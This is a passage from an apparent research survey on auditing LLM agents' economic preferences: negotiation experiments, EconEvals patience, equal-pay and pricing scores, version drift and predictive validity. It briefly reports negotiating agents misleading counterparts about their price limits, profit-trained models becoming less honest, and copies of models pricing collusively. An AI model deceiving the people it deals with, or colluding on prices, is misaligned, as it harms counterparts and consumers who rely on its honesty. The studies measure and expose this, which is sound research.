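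The tendency towards an even split could come from a dislike of inequality or from a failure to work out the equilibrium. Some of the agents' mistakes clearly reflect a lack of skill. The prompts told them to reject any contract with an expected loss, but one side accepted such a contract in 36% of GPT-4o mini's deals and 20% of Qwen2.5 14B's. The rate was 0.6% for the mid-tier models and zero for the flagships. In about four-fifths of these cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than the goods were expected to earn, which is easy to do by accident because expected revenue depends on uncertain demand.

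### Why an agent gives ground

An agent that concedes may be generous, impatient, eager to close a deal or poor at bargaining. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reviews research on over 25 million eBay negotiations, which found that more patient buyers paid less and experienced bargainers captured more of the surplus. A human buyer who overpays could therefore lack patience or experience. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, suggest that language models may also concede because training has made them too agreeable. Araujo and Uhlig considered the same explanation for generous offers in the ultimatum game.

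*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) documented concessions of this kind in the May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values of between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. The players took turns proposing trades, three times each.

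The researchers recruited 216 people, paid them their gains in cash, and then replayed the same starting positions with language models and with a program designed for the game. This "Bayesian" program estimated what the other players' chips were worth to them, updated its estimates after each response, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain. Each group contained only one type of player.

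With three colours, people achieved 59% of the highest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Gemini achieved 42% to 45% across the versions of the game, and the Bayesian program 74% to 80%. People tended to swap equal numbers of chips, while the language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and were more likely to propose trades that would cost them money. The Bayesian program asked for more than it gave, and the other players often refused.

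Whatever one GPT-4o player gave away went to another, so the total gain doesn't measure how much a player loses by conceding. Testing GPT-4o in mixed groups would show whether tougher players could exploit it. The proposals also don't show whether GPT-4o offered a losing trade out of generosity, because it miscounted, or to make sure the trade was accepted. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of limited reasoning from those of social norms.

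Better prompting may remove some of the weakness in newer models. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and given extra structure in their prompts did better than people in a group bargaining game.

### When knowing more earns less

Changing only what an agent knows can rule out some of these motives. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Each model played both sides, 80 times per condition. In some conditions both sides knew each other's price limits, while in others one side knew only the range that the other's limit came from.

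The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Model | Both sides know both limits | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56% | 58% | 35% |

The less-informed side did better in every case, although economic theory generally predicts that the better-informed side will capture most of the surplus. The less-informed side opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds of the negotiations, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew everything. The informed side opened less aggressively than it did under full information and conceded more.

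A dislike of inequality can't explain this, because the informed agent knew where the even split was and still accepted much less. Unconditional generosity is also unlikely, since the same models took about half when both sides knew the limits. The models weren't rushing to finish either, as the number of rounds was similar across conditions. The remaining explanations are weak bargaining and eagerness to agree. Miceli-Barone and colleagues lean towards a mixture, in which the informed agent settles because it knows that a beneficial deal exists.

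The messages also fit poorly with generosity, because the informed agents, who ended up with the smaller share, tried to mislead the other side. GPT-5.2 rated the honesty of their claims about their own limits from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness). The averages were between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 meant misleading but technically true. In one case, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. A second model scored the same conversations somewhat differently but ranked the experiments in nearly the same order.

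Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. Training it as a buyer lowered prices by about 45% of the surplus in the condition it had trained on, and training it as a seller raised them by 35% to 47%, depending on the method. Its honesty fell in both roles. One trained seller pushed the average price above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. A single model trained for both roles and made to play itself closed fewer deals and reduced the total gains. This training changes an agent's goal and its skill together, so it can't show whether the goal or the skill caused the original concessions.

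### Prices that ignore bargaining power

If a negotiated price reflects patience, it should change when one side is in a hurry. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Rationalis?* with a house sale, using four small OpenAI models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. The seller could accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. Each model negotiated with itself 100 times, and the researchers compared the results with data from people who did the same task.

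People typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint of the range acceptable to both sides. The median price was $228,500 for GPT-4.1 nano, $226,300 for o4-mini, and $225,000 for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. At $225,000, the seller got none of the surplus. Sellers running on three of the models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. A seller who does this will get a poor price however patient or selfish they are.

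Shah and colleagues then varied the time pressure on one or both sides and the strength of their alternatives to the deal. GPT-4o mini's median price stayed at $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1 nano's stayed between $233,800 and $235,000. Removing the description of the house and the prices of comparable homes affected GPT-4.1 mini more, lowering its price from at least $230,000 to $225,000 in every scenario. An auditor who converted these prices into discount factors would be measuring the effect of the property details.

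The study also shows that concession patterns are hard to interpret on their own. Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers and calculated a rigidity index:

rigidity = 1 − 1.32/(|a| × T)

Here *a* is the pace of concessions and *T* the number of rounds. A value near 1 means the concessions came in one short burst, and a value near 0 means they were spread over the negotiation. GPT-4.1 mini's buyers scored 0.008, compared with 0.64 for human buyers. The researchers read this as a sign of over-compliance, but those buyers paid the lowest price the seller could accept, so they were hardly over-compliant.

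The researchers conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which isn't enough to establish this. By contrast, Liang and Xu found that GPT-5.2 got a larger share than GPT-5 mini in both roles when the two played each other.

### Separating the bargainer from the opponent

When a model plays only against itself, a low price could mean a tough buyer or a soft seller. Liang and Xu therefore also paired the three flagship models with one another. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus, with the self-play results on the diagonal.

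| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max got the largest share as a buyer and gave away the most as a seller, whichever model it faced, though its lead over Gemini as a buyer was small when GPT-5.2 sold. A model that is generous, impatient or eager to agree should give ground in both roles, but Qwen3-Max was weak only as a seller. Its counteroffers when selling mostly added a margin to its costs, which ignores how much the buyer can afford to pay.

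Liang and Xu rank Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest negotiator because it had the highest average share against the other two models. That comparison isn't quite fair to Qwen3-Max, since Gemini's buyers faced Qwen as a soft seller and Qwen's buyers did not. Even a tournament between models can therefore be misleading if each model meets a different set of opponents.

A scripted opponent avoids the problem. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) fixes the opponent's rules, including how it responds to what the agent says, so that researchers can measure what it costs an agent to reveal its limit. With such an opponent, an auditor could test the possible motives one at a time:

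- **Generosity:** Tell the agent that nobody receives the opponent's profit. A generous agent should then concede less.
- **Impatience:** Make every deal take effect on the same date and require the same number of rounds. Conceding early then saves no time.
- **Eagerness to agree:** Pay the agent more for walking away than for accepting the offer. An agent that understands this and still accepts values agreement for its own sake.
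- **Lack of skill:** State exactly which offers the opponent will accept. If the agent now takes nearly all the surplus, its earlier concessions probably came from poor bargaining or caution about a refusal.

None of the experiments above includes the full set. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' changes in information and Liang and Xu's cross-play come closest, because they vary one condition while keeping the model the same.

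### How far instructions replace the default

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra studied how people's instructions affect the agents that negotiate for them. Participants wrote instructions for two AI agents, one to buy a used Toyota Camry and one to sell it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Participants could run practice negotiations before submitting their instructions. Their agents then bargained with other participants' agents, and participants received larger bonuses when their agents won more of the $4,000 surplus.

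All participants therefore had the same goal, so different goals couldn't explain why some did better. The results varied at least as much as those of people who negotiated directly, whereas only random variation would have remained if the model's defaults had determined the price. Numerical representations of the instructions' text accounted for 63% of the variation, while the writers' demographic and personality traits accounted for about 17%. Imas and colleagues call the ability to write effective instructions "machine fluency". Using better models made little difference.

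Many deals still split the surplus evenly, so the instructions didn't remove every regularity. The 63% also shows only that the text is related to the outcome, not which instructions work.

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which participants wrote and refined prompts for agents that then took part in over 120,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan reports that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, though many participants had expected ruthless ones to win. Warm agents closed more deals but claimed less value in each one, while dominant agents claimed more. An agent that concedes may therefore be following a sensible strategy, and an auditor who looks only at completed deals would miss its benefit.

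Other evidence suggests that simply asking an agent to be tough has little effect. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style, and used their answers to instruct the agents that bargained for them. A commentary, *Project Deal: The Uncomfortable Economics of Agent Inequality*, reports that asking for aggressive tactics raised sellers' opening prices but did not significantly affect their chance of a sale or, after controlling for the opening price, the final price. Agents running on the stronger model got better terms. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of instructions. Participants in the Camry experiment, by contrast, wrote and tested whole strategies, which can change much more than tone.

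Liang and Xu's results roughly measure how far an instruction overrides the default. Switching which side was impatient should have moved the buyer's share by about 78 percentage points, from 13% to 91%, but it moved the share by 31 points, about two-fifths as much. Liang and Xu report that patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how agents divided the surplus, but their experimental factors together explained only about 15% of the total variation. Most of the variation between individual negotiations had other sources, including the model's maker and chance.

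An instruction can also have the opposite of the effect that theory predicts. In Rubinstein's model, a buyer never gains by being less patient. Liang and Xu evaluated outcomes for a buyer whose true discount factor was 0.9, and five of the nine models earned more on average when the prompt gave a lower, less patient one. The best discount factor to state differed between models and between buying and selling, so someone who delegates a negotiation may not get the best deal by describing their patience honestly.

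## Repeating the tests on new model versions and over time

A company that builds a purchasing agent on one model will probably move it to a successor within a year or so. If the successor is less patient or more willing to accept a high price, the agent's behaviour will change even if its instructions stay the same, and an audit can detect this only if someone repeats it on the new model.

The broadest set of comparable results comes from EconEvals, the tests that produce the litmus, reliability and competency scores mentioned earlier. Fish and colleagues gave the same tasks to up to 16 commercial models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The three tests measure how a model trades off money now against more money later, a company's revenue against equal pay, and high prices against competitive ones. The researchers measured each model once, so the results compare models with their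 successors but can't show whether any single model changed.

### Money now or more money later

In the patience test, the model chooses for a user between $100 today and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The later sum varies in small steps, for example from $101 to $120 for a one-year wait. Fish and colleagues asked about 240 combinations of sum and delay, 20 times each, and swapped the order of the options half the time.

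If the user's annual interest rate is r, then $100 today is worth the same as

X = 100 × exp(rT)

after T years. At a rate of 5%, someone should refuse anything below $105.13 in a year and accept anything above it. A graph of how often they accept each sum would jump from 0 to 1 at that point. A model's graph usually rises more gradually, so Fish and colleagues compare it with the ideal jump for every candidate rate. They measure the area between the two, divide it by the width of the range of sums and subtract the result from 1. The rate that scores highest, averaged over the four delays, is the litmus score, and the value it achieves is the reliability score.

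Suppose a model refuses every one-year offer up to $105, accepts $106 half the time and accepts everything from $107. The best-fitting step function jumps at $106, which implies a rate of about 5.8%. The area between the step function and the graph of the model's acceptance rates is 0.5, and the range of offers is $19 wide, so the reliability is 0.97. A model that answered at random would score 0.5.

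For the competency score, the prompt adds that the user wants choices consistent with a given annual rate, and the score is the share of correct answers. The sums lie just above and below the correct cutoff, so a rough guess isn't enough. The 15 models that took this test scored between 0.94 and 1.00. Unlike the job-search problem, this task is easy enough that miscalculation can't explain much of the result.

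| Model and version date | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | All delays | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024) | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (May 2025) | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 6.9% | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (Aug 2025) | 8.4% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 0.88 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Sep 2025) | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 0.91 |
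| Claude 4.5 Haiku (Oct 2025) | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (Nov 2025) | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 7.4% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Jun 2025) | 4.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025) | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Nov 2025) | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 0.84 |
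| GPT-4o (Nov 2024) | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 (Apr 2025) | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 0.94 |
| o4-mini (Apr 2025) | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini (Aug 2025) | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Grok 3 Beta (2025) | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 0.88 |

For a one-month wait, the discount rate of Anthropic's models fell steadily from 12.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.8% for Claude 4.5 Opus, meaning the models became more patient. OpenAI's rate fell from 12.7% for GPT-4o to 5.4% for GPT-5. Google's fell from 12.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 6.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then rose to 24.8% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whereas extending the earlier trend would have predicted a further fall.

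These amounts are small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet required about $1.02 on top of the $100 to wait one month, and Claude 4.5 Opus required about 48 cents. The three Gemini models required $1.04, 57 cents and $2.09. Converting a one-month return into an annual rate multiplies each difference by about twelve.

Fish and colleagues suggest that models may add a fixed cost for waiting, which raises the apparent annual rate more for short delays. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's answers partly support this. A fixed cost of $1.20 plus an annual rate of 11% would produce apparent rates of about 25%, 13% and 12% for the three shorter delays, close to the model's own, but the five-year rate would be 11%, and the model's was 9%. In one of 20 trials, the model chose $100 over $105 a month later, and explained that the mental load of waiting would cost most users more than $5. An auditor who tested only one delay would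 mistake such a fixed cost for strong impatience.

Most of the newer models' rates lie between 4% and 7%, near what safe dollar savings paid at the time, so the test may be measuring something other than patience. Someone who can borrow and save at 5% should take the later sum whenever it returns more than 5%, however impatient they are, because they can borrow against it and spend the money today. A model that compares each offer with a savings account would show a stable rate of about 5% even if it had no preference about delay. If interest rates rose and a later model learned about it in training, its litmus score would rise too. Telling the model different savings rates would show whether its choices depend on them.

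### Thirty-six names

Fish and colleagues tested patience with 36 prompt variants and found little effect on the score, but the variation was very narrow. Each variant only added a sentence giving the user's name. They took the names from a well-known study of hiring discrimination, nine each that Americans associate with white women, white men, Black women and Black men.

They ran the variants on six models. Differences between models explained 97.9% of the variation in implied rates, while differences between names explained 0.31%, no more than expected by chance. The first figure is high partly because Gemini 3 Pro Preview's one-year rate is at least twice that of any of the other five. Gemini was also the only model to treat any group of names differently, with an average rate of 13.0% for women's names and 12.3% for men's.

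The result is evidence that a user's name doesn't distort the measurement, but it can't show that the measurement would stay the same if the question changed. Rewording the portfolio prompt and changing the model's role in the dictator game both had much larger effects than the user's name.

### Revenue or equal pay

In the second test, the model acts as a manager and assigns four tasks of different sizes to four workers in each of 30 periods. A worker's pay depends only on the size of the task, but the company earns 19 per unit of size when the most productive worker does it and 1 when the least productive does. Giving the most productive workers the largest tasks maximises revenue but makes pay very unequal. Equalising total pay costs the company about 30% of the highest possible revenue.

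The prompt tells the model to pursue both goals but not how to weigh them. The model has to work out the workers' productivity from earlier results, and it can leave notes for itself between periods. Fish and colleagues ran 18 versions with different task sizes.

Each run's score is its position on the line between the most equal assignment (0) and the one with the most revenue (1). The litmus score is the average of the run scores, and the reliability score is 1 minus the standard deviation of those scores. For the competency score, the model pursues one goal at a time. A simple rule that always gives the largest task to the lowest-paid worker scores about 97% on equality, so a high competency score doesn't require much sophistication.

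| Model | Litmus score | Reliability | Competency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
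| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| o4-mini | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Fifteen of the 16 models leaned towards equal pay, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 0.69, leaned towards revenue. Fish and colleagues advise using the scores to rank models, not as absolute measures, so Gemini's score doesn't mean that it would favour efficiency in every setting.

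A manager with no preference can also get a low score, because assigning workers at random earns about the same revenue as equalising their pay. By a rough calculation from the published settings, a random manager would have a litmus score of about 0.05 and a reliability of about 0.92, almost the same as Claude 4 Sonnet's. The competency scores make random assignment unlikely for most models, since they show that the models could equalise pay when told to. Fish and colleagues also checked how far each assignment fell short of the best available combinations of revenue and equality. The models that fell short were mostly those with low competency scores.

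For some models, the average score does not represent a typical run. Every run of Claude 4.1 Opus scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. Four profit-seeking runs and 14 equal ones would produce roughly its average of 0.19 and standard deviation of 0.35. Claude 4.5 Opus chose near-equality almost every time, so the two models differ mainly because the newer one no longer switches to profit-seeking.

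### High or competitive prices

The third test puts two copies of a model in competition. Each copy sells its own product, sees the other's past prices and has instructions to maximise its own profit over 300 periods. Fish and colleagues compare the average price in the last 50 periods with two benchmarks. One is the competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone. The other is the collusive price, which maximises the sellers' combined profit:

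score = (average price − competitive price) / (collusive price − competitive price)

Fish and colleagues set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. With the published settings and a production cost of $1, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the collusive price about $1.92. For the competency score, they have each model set prices alone three times and count how often it settles on the most profitable price.

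| Model | Litmus score | Reliability | Competency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.72 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.14 | 0.76 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.61 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.73 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 3 of 3 |

Newer models from all three companies priced more competitively. In this market, GPT-4o's score corresponds to a price of about $1.79 and GPT-5's to about $1.49. Gemini 2.5 Pro never found the best price when it was alone in the market, so its score of 0.29 is weak evidence of its objective.

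The decline may not have continued. In other work, Fish and colleagues found more collusive pricing by GPT-5.2 than they did here for GPT-5. But GPT-5.2 ran in a different set-up and at high reasoning effort, while GPT-5 ran at its default effort, so either the version or the settings could explain the difference.

The same problem affects other comparisons between generations. For example, GPT-5 has a separate reasoning stage that GPT-4.1 lacks. Fish and colleagues used each company's default settings, which is sensible for predicting what customers will get, but it means that the way a model answers often changes along with the version. The Claude comparisons avoid this problem because extended reasoning was off for all the Claude models that offered it.

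### Telling drift from noise

A score may change between two versions by chance. The usual test divides the change by its standard error. For the pay and pricing tests, this can be calculated from the published reliability scores. Subtracting the reliability score from 1 gives the standard deviation across runs, and dividing that by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard error of each version's average score.

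The pay score rose by 0.46 from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The standard errors of the two scores are 0.18/√18 = 0.042 and 0.11/√18 = 0.026, which combine to √(0.042² + 0.026²) = 0.050. The rise is about nine standard errors, far too large to be explained by chance. The score fell by 0.18 from Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude 4.5 Opus, which is only 2.2 standard errors because the older model's scores varied so much.

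The dictator game offers a more instructive case. Cook and colleagues estimated greed aversion, γ, for two successive versions of the same open-weight model. In logarithms, it was 0.423 for Mistral Small 3.1, with a standard error of 0.034, and 0.840 for Mistral Small 3.2, with a standard error of 0.059. The test gives

(0.840 − 0.423) / √(0.034² + 0.059²) = 0.417 / 0.068 ≈ 6.1

A difference of six standard errors would almost never arise by chance. Converting the logarithms back to γ gives an increase from 1.53 to 2.32, or about 52%, with a 95% range of 33% to 73%.

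That certainty is misleading. The standard errors come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the answers a model has already given and re-estimates γ each time. This shows how much the estimate would vary if the auditor collected more answers of the same kind, but it can't account for wordings that are missing from the data. These estimates seem to describe only the prompts that include the words "You are Player A".

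Other prompts show how much this matters. The regressions by Cook and colleagues give average offers for three roles, with and without a request for reasons:

| Prompt | Mistral Small 3.1 | Mistral Small 3.2 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 43.7% | 51.2% | +7.5 |
| Player A, with reasons | 50.1% | 49.1% | −1.0 |
| Participant | 15.9% | 29.2% | +13.3 |
| Participant, with reasons | 22.3% | 27.1% | +4.8 |
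| Adviser | 0.8% | 5.7% | +4.9 |
| Adviser, with reasons | 7.2% | 3.6% | −3.6 |

The newer version offered more in four of the six prompts and less in two, with an average change of 4.3 percentage points. If we treat the six prompts as a random sample of possible wordings, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so the change is only 1.7 standard errors from zero. This estimate is rough because the regression assumes that asking for reasons has the same effect in every role, so the six changes are not independent. Even so, testing several wordings casts doubt on a result that looked overwhelming with one.

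If rewording typically changed each version's γ by about 15%, the difference between versions would fall below two standard errors, overturning the original result. Masking and changes of role moved these models' offers by far more than a 15% change in γ would require.

Results for patience in the job-search task are equally mixed. Between the same two model versions, the estimated discount factor rose from 0.18 to 0.32 when the prompt described a financial asset, but fell from 0.23 to 0.14 with the market prompt and from 0.64 to 0.47 with the job prompt. An auditor who used only one of these prompts would have reported a clear change in patience and could have got its direction wrong.

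### What a proper drift test would include

A better test would give both versions the same set of wordings, chosen before anyone sees the results. For each wording, the auditor would subtract the older version's score from the newer one's, then average these differences. The standard error of that average is

standard deviation of the differences / √(number of wordings)

Repeating the same question reduces only the random variation in the answers, so an auditor has to add more wordings to reduce the uncertainty that comes from wording. In the Mistral comparison, the changes had a standard deviation of about 6 points across wordings, so an auditor would need at least a dozen wordings for an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point shift.

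The prompt wordings must also measure the same thing. The adviser prompt tests skill more than preference, so an auditor should analyse it separately. Excluding it from the Mistral comparison raises the average change to about 6 points, but the remaining four prompts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

As a control, the auditor should retest the old version on the same day as the new one, with the same temperature, standing instructions and reasoning setting. If the old version's score has changed since its first test, the cause is something other than the new version, such as a change in the software that runs the model. The size of that change also shows how much variation to expect when nothing is supposed to have changed.

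Dictator offers can't separate γ from the choice noise λ, so an apparent change in γ may partly reflect how the fitting procedure divided the two. The offers do determine the ratio (γ − ½)/λ, which rose from 3.5 to 6.2 for the Mistral models. An auditor who tracked this ratio or the offers themselves would avoid reporting a change in a number that the data can't determine.

Regular monitoring also produces false alarms. An auditor who checks ten parameters every month makes 120 comparisons a year, and at the usual 5% threshold about six of them would look significant even if nothing had changed. A stricter threshold, or a rule that any alarm must recur when the test is repeated with new wordings, would remove most of these.

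### One name, several models

Comparing results across versions or over time assumes that the auditor knows which model answered. A dated identifier is supposed to refer to one fixed release, or snapshot, but an alias is a name that the company can redirect to a newer model without any warning in the results.

Buchanan and Foster write that every model in their portfolio study had a stable version identifier, although the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was an alias. If a repeat of the study found that this model's risk aversion had doubled, nobody could tell whether Google had pointed the alias to a different model or the measurement had varied. Recording the date of each run helps only if someone can later find out which model the alias referred to on that date.

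Fish and colleagues list dated versions for most of their models. They tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so their results may not apply to the version OpenAI first released in May 2024.

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, is the best-known warning that a model can change while keeping the same name. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The June version was also less willing to answer opinion surveys. A similar change could distort a preference audit. If a model starts refusing some questions, its remaining answers may imply a different objective even though the choices it would make have not changed.

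A model can also be retired before an audit is complete. Google withdrew Gemini 1.5 Pro before Fish and colleagues ran the competency part of their patience test. The model's reliability of 0.75 was the lowest of the 16 models, and nobody can now check whether poor arithmetic was the cause. The missing result affects the whole Google comparison, because the fall from 12.4% to 6.8% starts from this model. Running every part of an audit at the same time would prevent such gaps.

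Open-weight models avoid most of these difficulties. Anyone who has downloaded Mistral Small 3.1 can test it again in ten years with exactly the same parameters. Cook and colleagues left out GPT-4 and Claude partly for this reason. But an audit of open-weight models can't reveal the preferences of the commercial models that many people's agents run on.

### Older and newer generations

Researchers can also compare generations using questions from psychology instead of estimated parameters. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, with a large advanced model, a smaller one and a predecessor from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The predecessors included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2, and the advanced models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the comparison covers models from 2023 and 2024.

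Each model answered each of 16 questions 100 times, and six of the questions were about preferences. One of these, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, first gives the participant $1,000 and offers a choice between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. It then gives the participant $2,000 and offers a choice between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both cases, but most people take the certain gain in the first case and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues classified an answer as rational if it followed standard theory, as human-like if it repeated the common human mistake, and as "other" if it did neither.

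Newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to the six preference questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On the ten questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, newer and larger models answered more rationally. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly correct answers to two questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

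Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback pulls preferences towards human ones, while more data and computing power improve beliefs. The preference results could also come from recall, because the prompts stayed close to famous published questions and a larger model may better remember the typical human answer. The 100 repetitions of each question all use the same wording, so they don't help separate these explanations. The effects of model age and size are also hard to separate. For example, the study treats GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but it is also newer.

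The trend in beliefs is another reason to measure beliefs separately from preferences. If a new version estimates probabilities more accurately, it may choose different investments or wait for different job offers while valuing outcomes exactly as before.

The move towards human-like preferences may not have lasted either. Ge and colleagues found that some reasoning models came close to maximising the expected payoff in their gambles. Bini and colleagues did not test reasoning models like these.

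### No long-running audit yet

No published preference audit appears to have repeated the same economic tasks on the same models at regular intervals. Ross and colleagues presented their 2024 method as a way to evaluate economic biases over time, and Cook and colleagues proposed continuous monitoring, but neither group did this. Fish and colleagues came closest, collecting data between December 2024 and January 2026. The newest model they tested dates from November 2025, and companies have since replaced many of the models in the study.

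Researchers could start a series of repeated tests with existing methods. Fish and colleagues have published their code, and the patience test needs only 4,800 short answers per model. Rerunning it on the dated versions that companies still offer would show how much a score changes when the model stays the same, which has not yet been measured. These reruns have to happen before the companies retire those versions too.

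## Checking whether inferred objectives predict behaviour in other tasks

An estimate of greed aversion or patience is useful only if it predicts choices the auditor hasn't tested, a property psychologists call predictive validity.

The easiest choices to forecast are answers to new questions from the same task, such as more pairs of portfolios in the same wording. Choices in a different task that should depend on the same preference are harder to forecast. Choices in real use are the hardest. There, the model handles someone's money and works with documents and tools that no test includes. Most of the checks described so far cover only new questions from the same task.

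Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the portfolio estimates for Gemma 4 31B (ρ = 0.0045 and κ = 1.482) carry over to a simpler task. The model must choose between a certain return of 8% and a coin flip between 0% and 20%. The coin flip has a mean and a standard deviation of 10, so its value is 10 − 0.0045 × (10² + 10²) = 9.1. The certain return is worth 8 − 0.0045 × 8² = 7.7. Multiplying the difference by κ gives about 2.1 logits, so the estimates predict that the model will take the coin flip 89% of the time. They also predict that it would be indifferent at a certain return of 9.5%. If the model usually took the certain 8%, the estimates would have failed to transfer.

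A forecast should also beat a simple baseline. All twelve models in the portfolio task were somewhat risk-averse, so an auditor could assume that every model has the average ρ. A separate estimate for each model is worth the effort only if it predicts that model's choices better than the average does.

The published job-search results allow a rough check of whether a model's inferred patience holds across two versions of a task. Cook and colleagues presented the same problem as a search for work and as an exchange of financial assets, and average discount factors are available for seven models in both versions. If patience were a stable trait, models with higher discount factors in one version would tend to have higher ones in the other. The correlation is about −0.2, which gives no sign of a positive relationship, though seven models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

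### Equality and political slant

The main evidence that an economic test score predicts something outside the test comes from Fish and colleagues. They compared their scores for how models trade off revenue against equal pay with ModelSlant, a study in which Americans judged the partisan slant of models' answers. Companies whose models leaned more towards equal pay also had models whose answers were judged more favourable to the Democratic Party.

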